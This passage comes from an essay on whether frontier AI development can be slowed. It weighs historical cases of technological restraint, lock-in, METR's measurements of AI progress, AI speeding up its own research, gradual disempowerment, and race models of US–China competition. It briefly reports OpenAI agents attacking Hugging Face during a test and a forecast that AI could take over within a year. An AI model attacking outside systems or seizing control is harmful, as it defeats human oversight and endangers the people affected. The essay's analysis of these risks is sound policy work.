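Thomas Midgley, the engineer who had discovered that lead stops engines from knocking, also led the team that developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as refrigerants in 1928. CFCs don't burn and aren't very toxic, so manufacturers used them in refrigerators and later in aerosol cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, which protects life from ultraviolet light. A chlorine atom removes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, loses it to a loose oxygen atom, and can then react with more ozone. One chlorine atom can destroy about 100,000 ozone molecules this way.

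The United States banned CFCs in most aerosol cans in 1978, but refrigerator makers had no good replacement and the industry resisted further limits. In May 1985 British scientists reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica each spring. DuPont, the largest producer, backed international limits the following year. In September 1987, 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Governments soon tightened this to a full phase-out, by 1996 in rich countries and 2010 in poorer ones, with a few exemptions. The treaty restricted trade in CFCs with countries that had not joined, and a fund helped poorer members pay for the change. Every member of the United Nations has since joined.

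Some manufacturers violated the ban on the chemical CFC-11. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of it had risen by about a quarter since 2012. Other researchers traced around half or more of the rise to eastern China, and by 2019 emissions had fallen back. The violations were fairly easy to detect because the gas travels and monitoring stations in other countries can measure it.

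Not every part of the ban was worth its cost. After American regulators removed CFC asthma inhalers from sale at the end of 2008, the price insured patients paid for an inhaler rose from about $14 to about $25, even though inhalers had been a tiny source of emissions. Overall, though, governments changed the technology's form, and people kept their refrigerators with a different chemical inside. Mechanize could fairly point out that CFCs had good substitutes, but those substitutes arrived sooner because regulation had created a market for them.

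### Biological weapons

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969. Germs act slowly and can infect the attacker's own side, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter its enemies. His advisers also saw little sense in developing a cheap weapon that poorer countries could copy. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. It bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons, but it has no inspectors.

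The Soviet Union helped write the treaty and broke it from the beginning. Around 1973 it created Biopreparat, an outwardly civilian organisation that hid weapons research. By some estimates the whole programme eventually employed as many as 60,000 people. In April 1979 a military plant in Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores into the air, killing at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists believed them. Defectors revealed the size of the programme from 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted the military's role in the outbreak in 1992. Two years later Matthew Meselson and colleagues showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind of the plant.

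This is the worst precedent for an AI treaty based on promises. The Soviet Union ran an enormous illegal programme for about seventeen years, and other countries could not prove it. But the breach did less damage to the treaty than Dafoe's mechanism might suggest. The Soviet Union gained no decisive advantage, so the United States had little reason to restart its own programme even when it suspected cheating. If a secret AI programme gave its owner a large lead, rivals would find it much harder not to respond.

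### Heritable gene editing

Heritable gene editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that the resulting child can pass the change on. It became much more practical in 2012, when researchers showed how to use CRISPR, a bacterial defence system, to cut DNA at a chosen place. In April 2015 Chinese scientists reported the first attempt to edit human embryos, using ones that could not develop into babies. The edits often failed or hit the wrong place. That December an international summit said it would be irresponsible to create edited babies until scientists had settled the safety questions and there was broad social agreement. Congress barred American regulators from considering applications for such work.

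In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable a gene that HIV uses to enter cells, although doctors already had a simpler way to prevent the father from passing on his infection. Several foreign scientists had known or suspected what he was doing but had not made it public. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Françoise Baylis and colleagues found in 2020 that 75 countries prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy and none explicitly permitted it.

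Societies have given up little by holding back on heritable editing so far, because most couples at risk of passing on a serious genetic disease can have doctors test their embryos and implant a healthy one. They could give up more if editing ever safely prevented common conditions such as heart disease. In 2025 a company called Preventive said it had raised about $30 million to study whether heritable editing could be made safe, and Altman was among its reported backers. Mechanize's point about cloning applies here too, since a generation or less is a short test of restraint when a technology's benefits would take decades to appear.

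### Nuclear power

The decline of nuclear power in the United States was only partly deliberate, and it shows how hard it can be to tell whether a society steered away from a technology or market conditions turned against it. American utilities ordered around 40 reactors in 1973. Growth in electricity demand then slowed, interest rates rose, and changing safety rules made construction slower and more expensive. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered between 1975 and 1978, and many cancellations came before the accident at Three Mile Island.

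France made the opposite choice. After the oil shock of 1973, its government committed to a huge reactor-building programme, and the nuclear share of French electricity rose from under 10% to about 75% by 1990. France and the United States had access to much the same technology, but how widely each country used it depended heavily on politics.

Germany chose to abandon nuclear power. After the accident at Fukushima in March 2011, it shut eight reactors almost at once, and it closed the last three in April 2023. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that the phase-out was causing about 1,100 extra deaths a year, because coal plants replaced much of the lost power and polluted the air. Japan closed its reactors for safety checks, and electricity prices rose. Matthew Neidell and colleagues estimated that people used less heating as a result, which caused at least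 1,280 deaths between 2011 and 2014.

Mechanize is right that substitutes made nuclear power easier to give up. But a substitute can be more dangerous than what it replaces, as coal is, and the German government chose to close its reactors before its coal plants. A ban on new AI models could do similar harm if it kept hospitals using a less accurate one.

### Other temptations that people resisted

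Katja Grace, co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, has collected further cases in which people held back from a technology despite strong reasons to pursue it. AI Impacts calls these "resisted technological temptations". In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Grace lists gene drives, human cloning, geoengineering and a good deal of medical research.

One of Grace's examples is vaccines against group A streptococcus, a bacterium that can lead to rheumatic heart disease. Some children vaccinated in a small trial in the 1960s developed rheumatic fever, and in 1979 American regulators issued a rule that discouraged work on such vaccines for about 26 years. Grace notes that the infection was killing around 500,000 people a year. The rule can't be responsible for all those deaths, because there was still no licensed vaccine many years after its repeal. But it probably stayed in force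 longer than was useful, and it affected research well beyond the United States. Developers elsewhere were free to continue but mostly didn't, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that someone will always develop a technology if others hold back.

Geoengineering is evidence that a cheap, powerful technology can go unused. Aircraft could cool the planet by spreading reflective particles in the stratosphere, and some researchers put the initial cost at only a few billion dollars a year. Many governments could afford that, but none has done it. In 2021 Harvard researchers cancelled a balloon flight over Sweden that would only have tested equipment, after objections from the Saami Council, which represents indigenous people in the region. The case is still consistent with Dafoe's argument, because a country that cooled the planet would cool its rivals too and gain no lead over them.

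### Where AI falls

The cases differ in ways that help to explain how well restraint worked.

| Technology | Incentive to use it | Number of actors | Ease of detection | Substitutes | How long restraint held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Moderate | Few large producers, many users | Easy, from the air | Good, after some years | Since 1989, with a serious breach after 2012 |
| Biological weapons | Weak for nuclear powers | Many states | Very hard | Nuclear and conventional weapons | Since 1975 for most states; the Soviet Union never complied |
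| Heritable gene editing | Weak now, perhaps strong later | Many laboratories and clinics | Hard before a birth | Embryo testing | Since 2012, with one known breach in 2018 |
| Nuclear power | Moderate | About 30 countries | Very easy | Coal, gas, hydropower and renewables | Never worldwide; decades in some countries |
| Frontier AI | Very strong | A few companies, mostly in two countries | Fairly easy for large training runs, hard for software advances | Existing models and specialised AI, for some uses | Weeks or months, at single companies |

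AI looks hardest to steer when judged by the incentives to develop it. A better model can earn money almost at once, and it may help its owner build the next one. None of the four technologies offered comparable rewards. Governments also expect military advantages from AI, so Dafoe's mechanism should apply more strongly to AI than it did to refrigerators.

An AI agreement would need fewer signatures than the Montreal Protocol did, because only a few companies can train a frontier model today, and most of them are American or Chinese. This advantage will shrink if training gets cheaper. Inspectors can find a large data centre, but they would have trouble telling from outside whether its chips were training a forbidden model or running an old one. They also couldn't detect an improved algorithm by sampling the air, as they can with the chemicals the Montreal Protocol restricts.

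Whether a technology has a substitute depends on what people want it to do. A specialised AI system might design drugs as well as a general one, and existing models can do plenty of office work. But nothing obvious would replace a system that could do a whole laboratory's research by itself. People who want restraint to last therefore have a reason to improve the safer alternatives.

The incentive also depends on what people believe. Grace argues that winning a race to build AI gains nothing if the winner can't control it, so refusing to build it takes no sacrifice. Nixon gave up germ weapons partly because he thought they were of little use. If the leaders of the United States and China came to see uncontrolled superintelligence the same way, AI would move much closer to biological weapons in the table. At present, many of the people building superintelligence think they can control it.

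### How a list of cases can mislead

Suppose people have tried to restrain 100 powerful technologies and succeeded with 20. Mechanize could write an accurate essay about the failures, and AI Impacts could write a longer, equally accurate one about the successes, but neither essay would show the success rate. Grace's examples refute the claim that restraint never works, but they can't show how often it does. A fairer test would start with proposals for restraint, chosen without regard to whether they succeeded.

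Even then, some successes would be doubtful, because people may have abandoned a technology that didn't work well and later credited a treaty. Some failures would be missing, because a secret programme counts as restraint until somebody exposes it. Anyone compiling the table in 1978 would have recorded the Biological Weapons Convention as a success, although the Soviet Union was secretly violating it.

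The periods in the last column are also hard to compare, because most of them haven't ended. The ban on CFCs has lasted since 1989 and might last for centuries, while the one on edited babies could fail next year. A period that is too short for one purpose may also be long enough for another. Thirty years without human cloning is weak evidence that people will never clone anyone, but a thirty-year pause in frontier AI would be longer than almost any delay in Bostrom's tables.

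## How long a technology stays open to change

*The social control of technology* (Collingridge, 1980) describes a "dilemma of control". People can change a technology most easily while it is new and nobody depends on it, but they don't yet know enough about its harms to justify the trouble. By the time the harms are obvious, "control has become costly and slow", in a passage quoted by *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty*.

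One of his examples is the car. In 1908 engineers and lawmakers could easily have changed how people built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution. Decades later everyone could see the smog, but by then millions of people had bought homes they could reach only by car. *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes much of the later difficulty of changing a technology to groups like these, which form around it and want it to continue.

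Leaded petrol doesn't quite fit the pattern, because Yandell Henderson described the danger in 1925, when few cars used it. The companies won that argument anyway. *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty* goes further and denies that Collingridge's problem is a true dilemma. One reason to agree is that knowledge grows and control weakens gradually, so there may be some years when people know enough to act and still can. For AI, much depends on how long that period lasts.

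### How an early lead becomes permanent

*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, by the economist W. Brian Arthur (1983), showed how a technology can become entrenched without anyone intending it. In its model, two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. Half the buyers naturally prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. Each buys once and keeps what they bought. The model has *increasing returns*, meaning each technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it, for example because its makers learn from experience.

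Suppose two technologies, A and B, compete for two kinds of buyer. One kind values A at $250 more than B, the other values B at $250 more than A, and each past buyer of a technology adds $100 to its value. While neither technology leads by more than two buyers, people buy the one they prefer. Once A is three buyers ahead, its lead is worth $300, so every later buyer chooses A, including those who would otherwise prefer B.

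A starts with an even chance of taking the whole market. After a single purchase of A, that chance rises to two in three, and with a lead of two it is five in six. The market is decided after nine buyers on average, and in one case out of four after the first three. If A wins, it is because a few people who liked it arrived first, though a historian might later look for the reason that A was better.

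If a government acts as soon as A is three buyers ahead, a subsidy of just over $50 can persuade the next person who prefers B to buy it. A thousand buyers later, the subsidy would have to exceed $100,000. This illustrates the second half of Collingridge's dilemma. Even if everyone would have been $1,000 better off had they all chosen B, no single buyer would gain by switching. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) adds that expectations can make lock-in worse, since people who expect A to win have a reason to choose it early.

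Economists disagree about how often this matters. A sceptical entry on path dependence at FindLaw counts a case as lock-in only if a better alternative exists, people know about it, and switching to it wouldn't cost much. Governments can also break lock-in by moving everybody at once. Arthur illustrates his model with drivers choosing a side of the road. Small incentives would never have made Sweden's drivers switch sides, but the government moved all traffic from the left to the right overnight in September 1967, twelve years after voters had heavily rejected the idea.

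Businesses can often replace one chatbot with another in days, so they are not very locked in to a particular AI model, but they may be much more locked in to AI itself. A hospital that has dismissed the staff who planned its operations can't quickly go back to planning by hand, even though it can change its software supplier. Arthur's model also leaves out owners who set prices, whereas an AI company can sell below cost to build a lead.

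### Four months and four years

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks they can do. A model's *time horizon* is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. In *Import AI 455*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) lists the best figure for each year: about 30 seconds in 2022, 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024, 6 hours in 2025 and 12 hours in early 2026, an increase of more than ten doublings.

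In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the doubling time of the time horizon at 89 days since 2024 and at six to seven months since 2019. Later estimates by the UK's AI Security Institute and by Anthropic are about four months. Over the time it takes to pass a law, these differences compound and become very large. The table shows how many times longer the horizon would become.

| Doubling time | Law takes two years | Law takes four years |
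|---|---|---|
| 89 days | about 300 times | about 87,000 times |
| 4 months | 64 times | about 4,100 times |
| 7 months | 11 times | about 116 times |

If the length of work that AI systems can do doubles every four months, a bill drafted for systems that do an hour's work would take effect when they could do about two years' work. If it doubles every seven months, they could do about three weeks' work by then. Neither figure is a reliable forecast. METR warned in May 2026 that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and a correction in March had lowered its figures for recent models by up to 20%. The tasks are also mostly well-defined software work, and the horizons include jobs that the system fails half the time, which a manager would hesitate to hand over.

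It is fairly normal for a large law to take four years. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and the Act entered into force in August 2024. Legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models partway through because OpenAI released ChatGPT nineteen months after the proposal. Even the Montreal Protocol, which governments agreed on quickly, took 28 months from the report of the ozone hole to the first signatures, which is enough time for seven doublings at the four-month rate.

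How long AI stays open to change depends on how quickly people adopt it as well as how quickly it improves. The car became hard to control as people rearranged their lives around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that to happen much more slowly with AI than laboratories improve it. If they are right, lawmakers may have years to deal with AI in hospitals or schools. They have much less time to deal with dangers that arise inside a laboratory, because those can appear before anyone outside adopts the technology.

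### Whether AI research has begun to drive itself

Lawmakers would have even less time if AI were speeding up its own development. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who was leading. The share is also a poor guide to speed. If Claude did its 26% instantly and the rest took as long as before, all the work together would go only 1.35 times as fast.

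Better evidence came in November, when a METR team published the results of eleven weeks' work at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on test scores for unreleased models, computing records and interviews with staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the main result, that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, mostly by assisting human researchers.

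The estimate varies with the method. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the tests are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warned that the tests cover easily checked tasks, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look better. Employees said in informal polls that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence. Since the company is moving only twice as fast, the employees are probably overestimating their gains or spending time waiting for something else.

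Anthropic's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" is progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the reason. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra quotes the company's statement in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) separately found it plausible that the mid-July models had crossed the company's early warning threshold, though it agreed that they posed a low risk of catastrophe.

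Progress can double in speed without continuing to accelerate by itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) define *self-sustaining acceleration* in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* as progress that speeds up even with a fixed number of human researchers and a fixed amount of training compute. Better algorithms make better models, which help to find still better algorithms, but each improvement also tends to be harder to find than the last. Acceleration sustains itself only if the added help from better models outweighs the added difficulty.

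The calculation starts with algorithmic efficiency, which rises as developers need less compute for a given ability. Efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling each year, so to keep up the pace, research effort has to double each time efficiency doubles. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. For those gains to double research effort, each point has to raise research productivity by about 15%.

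Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure by comparing two Claude models 16 points apart. Anthropic's engineers had reported a fourfold gain in productivity from using Claude, which works out at about 9% a point, compounded (1.09^16 ≈ 4). At that rate, doubling efficiency would raise research effort by only about half, and progress would gradually slow unless the company added people or chips. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is too high, which would make the true figure lower, but they also think it has been rising.

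In September the futurist Ramez Naam estimated in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* that the loop would have to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself. His October follow-up, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, argues that large groups of agents help to solve many problems quickly but add much less on the hardest ones. Naam and Cunningham's group agree that the loop was too weak, but he puts it at no more than a fifth of the necessary strength and they put it at about three-fifths. If the group's estimate is right, a few better models might close the gap.

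Both estimates came before METR's report, which makes the 9% look out of date but doesn't settle the matter, because Anthropic was also adding compute throughout the year. If the newest internal model scored 20 points above the older of the two Claude models and really made researchers 12 times as productive, the gain would be about 13% per point, close to the threshold. The twelvefold figure is almost certainly too high, but nobody outside the company can say by how much.

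Forecasters have nonetheless changed their minds. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi reports that the safety researcher Paul Christiano now thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months, and that he wants a pause. Zvi himself puts the chance of AI fully automating AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He adds that a plan should work either way, which seems right given how poor the measurements are. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* doubts that the debate deserves so much attention. That is a reasonable view for lawmakers, since a four-month doubling time is already far too fast for a four-year law to keep up with.

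### Losing influence a step at a time

People could also lose the ability to change course while AI advances slowly. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and films need audiences and actors. If AI systems take over these roles, institutions lose a reason to serve people, even if nobody decides to hand over control.

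A government that gets most of its revenue from taxes on wages has good reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated and reasonably content. As AI does more of the work, more of that revenue would come from a few companies with large data centres, and a general strike would become a smaller threat than a company's decision to move. The government would then listen to the companies a little more each year. Amodei gives the starker example of a fully automated army of drones, which might carry out an unlawful order that professional soldiers may refuse.

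Each step makes the next more attractive. Once companies use AI to write their legal arguments, a regulator needs AI to read them, and once both do, an official who insists on reading everything herself becomes the bottleneck. These are Arthur's increasing returns, except that people are also losing the means to reverse the process. Voters in a city that regrets its motorways can still close them, but a population that has lost its economic and political influence may be unable to reverse its dependence on AI even if it sees the problem.

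One objection is that people can have power without being useful. Pensioners vote, shareholders appoint directors, and the owners of AI systems could live well on the profits. This is true, but only while the state enforces their rights, and Kulveit and colleagues worry that the state may stop doing so. These rights also help people who own shares much more than people who own nothing.

Norway offers some support for the objection. Its government has earned a lot of money from oil since the 1970s, yet it remains democratic and spends the money largely on its citizens. Many other oil states did much worse. But Norway was a well-run democracy before it found oil, and it still needs Norwegians to run its hospitals and its army, so it is only a partial test of the objection.

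Another objection is that people with loyal AI advisers would notice what was happening and resist. An adviser could warn a worker that her influence was shrinking, but it couldn't make her employer keep her if a rival was saving money by replacing its staff, so workers would still have to act together. Some critics also think the danger is a few people gaining power over everyone else, and that "human disempowerment" is a misleading name for it. They are probably right, at least about the early stages, and a country that prevented such a concentration of power would have dealt with much of the problem.

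One advantage of slow change is that people can measure it. A government could track what share of its revenue comes from wages, or how many official decisions a person could still reverse, and act before the trend had gone far.

### Evidence first, or rules that expect to change

Amodei cites Collingridge's dilemma to explain why he at first asked only for transparency. Developers would disclose their safety procedures, tests and serious incidents, and lawmakers could later use that evidence to write precise rules. Anthropic supported state transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois. Amodei went further in 2026 mainly because of Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws.

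This approach avoids useless rules, but it uses up the time when rules are easiest to make. Amodei worries that the early steps governments are now taking are at least a year behind the technology. At the end of November, according to Common Dreams, he was still offering "an early outline of possible frontier AI legislation". Transparency justifies the delay only if someone is ready to act on what it reveals.

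Disclosure can also be incomplete. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about the pace of the company's research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to go faster. That is a real danger, but the public is left with METR's conclusion and very little of the reasoning. A regulator could see the evidence in private, as METR did, and would also have the power to act on it.

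In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024), Holden Karnofsky proposes starting risk management sooner and expecting mistakes. Other industries took decades to develop mature ways of managing risk, and he thinks AI will advance too quickly for that. He wants companies to develop safeguards the way they develop products, by releasing an early version, finding out what is wrong with it and improving it. His main example is the *if-then commitment*. A company might promise that if a model can help an amateur make a biological weapon, then the company will secure the model's weights to a certain standard before going further. It can promise this before anyone knows when, or whether, such a model will exist.

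Karnofsky asks critics to worry less about whether the first version of a company's promises is rigorous and more about how often the company revises them and whether it answers the questions it left open. He wants policymakers to encourage companies to do both. But a company can weaken a promise as easily as strengthen it, and will be most tempted to weaken it when it becomes expensive to keep. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, so his faith in companies' promises should be treated with some caution, though his argument applies to governments too.

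Collingridge thought that people would never become good enough at predicting a technology's effects, so they should prefer decisions they can reverse, correct and adapt. By that standard, a hospital that adopts an AI system should keep enough trained staff to manage without it, even though this is expensive and will look wasteful for years.

A waiting period applies the same idea to AI research. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic is testing a 14-day period. During the 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances its frontier, its staff may use the model for safety and security research but not to make the next generation more capable. METR's team spent eleven weeks studying the company and was still very unsure afterwards. By comparison, 14 days looks short, and the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law look about right.

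### When rules become hard to change

Early rules can also become hard to change. Amodei points out that a company can rewrite a voluntary policy much more easily than a legislature can amend a law. Rules also gain supporters, such as the firms that sell compliance tests and the companies that have already paid to pass them.

A fixed compute threshold is a good example of a rule that would become outdated. If a law covered only models trained with at least 10²⁷ calculations, it would cover today's frontier models. But if algorithmic efficiency keeps tripling each year, a developer could build an equally capable model with 10²⁵ calculations in a little over four years, and the law would not apply to it. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate of tenfold a year, at which rate this would take only two years. A law can avoid this problem by letting an agency move the threshold, but that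 gives more power to the agency and to whoever influences it.

Expiry dates do not reliably keep laws temporary. The US Congress passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Because it had moved so quickly, it set sixteen of the new surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005, but in 2006 it made fourteen of them permanent.

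## Competition between companies and between states

Even if Congress wrote an AI law quickly and revised it sensibly, the law would not bind a laboratory in Beijing. President Trump relied on this point in September 2026 when he refused to slow AI down. He said that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*.

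*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of how the danger of a race depends on how closely matched the rivals are and how much each would hate to lose.

### How much caution a lead buys

Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its *enmity* towards the rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care whose AI works, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's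 success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by choosing safety just below *s* − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects *s*(1 − *e*). The follower therefore has no reason to overtake as long as *s*(1 − *e*) is at least *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing first place, so it chooses Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ/*e* exceeds 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

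With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6 instead, the follower could win with a level of 0.4 and get an expected payoff of 0.4, compared with 0.3 if it let the leader win. With the same lead and an enmity of 0.2 or less, the leader can be completely safe, because the follower gains nothing by taking risks to beat it.

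In the first case, the leader expects 0.4 and the follower 0.2. Both would do better if they agreed to take full precautions, which would give the leader 1 and the follower 0.5. But the follower would then have good reason to break the agreement, because it could expect about 0.8 by lowering its safety to just under 0.8.

More teams usually make the race more dangerous. In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Let *n* be the number of teams and *μ* the highest possible capability. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *se* to it. But it also adds a risk of *ε* in the one case in *n* where it would have won anyway. The gain and the added risk balance when *s* = *μ*/(*en*), so each extra team makes every team less careful.

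The next table shows the chance of disaster, calculated with the paper's formulas, when enmity is 1 and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 2.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

Knowing more about capabilities makes the teams less safe. A leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions sharply, while one that doesn't know where its rivals are sets its precautions for an average race. Extra teams usually raise the risk, but they lower it slightly when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. This is because only weak teams cut corners in that case, and the strongest team is rarely weak when there are many.

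These results complicate the case for AI companies publishing more, because companies can use published test scores to see how close their rivals are. But companies can also publish evidence about their precautions, and without it, rivals have little reason to believe a promise to be careful.

### Where AI differs from the model

Nobody can measure a lead of 0.2 or an enmity of 0.5, so the model is more useful for identifying which changes reduce the risk than for estimating how large it is. Some of its assumptions also fit AI poorly.

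Armstrong and colleagues assume that only the winner can cause a disaster. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and a company in fifth place could have a similar accident. The race also has no obvious end, because companies release one model after another and the leader keeps changing. A company that falls behind in the spring can recover by the autumn, which should make losing less frightening than it is in the model, unless recursive self-improvement makes one lead permanent.

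The assumption that precautions always slow development is too pessimistic, because customers reward some alignment work, as Zuckerberg argues. Assuming that every team knows the risk, however, understates the danger, because a company that wrongly thinks its model is safe will take too few precautions even if it has no rivals.

The most important difference for policy is that the model treats capability as fixed, so the follower can't learn from the leader. AI companies learn from each other constantly, so the size of a lead depends partly on what the leader lets others see.

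### The closest rivals

The leading American AI companies are closer to each other than to their Chinese competitors, though politicians mostly talk about the race with China. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all released new models within eleven days in November 2025. These models scored 150, 154 and 150 respectively on the capabilities index kept by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, while the best Chinese models of that autumn scored about 145.

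In the race model, a close but fairly friendly rival can be worse for safety than a distant and hostile one. If the leader is ahead by only 0.05 and enmity is 0.25, its safety falls to 0.2, half the level in the earlier example. A rule that bound every American developer could therefore stop the closest race even if China ignored it. Antitrust law makes it hard for the companies to agree on such a rule, so the government would probably have to impose or permit it. The rule would also reduce the American lead over China.

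### How far behind China is

Since 2023, every model at the top of Epoch's index has been American. Chinese models have reached the same scores an average of seven months later, with a range of four to 14 months. According to NDTV, the British government's AI Security Institute estimated from its cybersecurity tests that leading Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at a record-low 6%, according to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, but that figure measures performance and doesn't convert easily into months.

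The blogger scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier* that a gap such as seven months normally measures how long ago American models were as good as Chinese ones are now. The time Chinese companies will need to match today's best American model may be different, and depends on chips, talent and how much the Americans let them copy.

In December 2026 the newsletter ChinaTalk published an analysis of how a slowdown in American AI development would affect the American lead over China. Its main figures come from the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. IFP estimates that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much AI compute as the top Chinese ones, counting what the Chinese laboratories rent abroad. Based on how ability has risen with compute in the past, the American laboratories should be about 13 months ahead. IFP thinks that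 Chinese companies make up about 6.5 of those months through *distillation*, training a model on the outputs of a rival's model.

Subtracting 6.5 months from 13 leaves 6.5, close to Epoch's figure of seven. The match is encouraging but may be partly luck. ChinaTalk's analyst thinks the real gap is about two months longer than Epoch's figure, because American companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them. IFP also had little evidence about distillation, and drew partly on experiments that the Chinese company DeepSeek ran with its R1 model.

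Distillation happens on a large scale. Toner (2026), a policy researcher at Georgetown University, told a Senate committee about a case involving some 24,000 accounts and 16 million exchanges with an American model. ChinaTalk reports that the Chinese company MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of those exchanges and focused on programming. It also reports that a later campaign by Alibaba involved 151 million exchanges.

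ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting", from the way a cyclist saves effort by riding close behind another. Besides distilling, a follower can buy last year's training data for a tenth of the price, read about methods that have already worked, or steal secrets. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. A small academic team nearly reproduced it within seven months of its release, although DeepMind had published only limited information.

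### Less compute or later releases

Suppose the American government told its companies to train with half as much compute. A sixteenfold compute advantage is four doublings, which IFP thinks together add 13 months to the American lead, or a little over three months each. Halving American compute would therefore cut the expected lead from 13 months to about 9.75. The United States would still be ahead by just under five months if Chinese companies won back half of that lead by copying, or by a little over three months if they won back the full 6.5 months.

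This holds for a single cut but not for a permanent cap. If American compute stopped growing and Chinese compute doubled every year, China would catch up in four years. ChinaTalk puts a limit on using AI to do AI research in the same category, but its effect is harder to estimate because nobody knows how much that research will speed up AI progress.

Delaying the release of finished models affects the gap differently, because Chinese companies have to wait longer to copy them. Suppose Chinese companies match each American model seven months after its release, and American companies start waiting six months before releasing anything. A model finished in January would come out in July and be matched the following February, so the gap between the best American and Chinese models, including unreleased ones, would grow from seven months to 13. Waiting longer than six months would add little, since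 IFP thinks Chinese companies would be only 13 months behind without any copying.

At first, though, customers would see the gap between the models on sale shrink to about a month, because no new American models would appear for half a year while Chinese companies went on catching up with the old ones. The gap would return to seven months as the Chinese companies ran out of recent models to copy and American releases resumed. American companies could lose business during that half-year. According to The Brussels Times, the American share of the text that passes through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many companies' models, has already fallen from about 70% to about 30% in a year.

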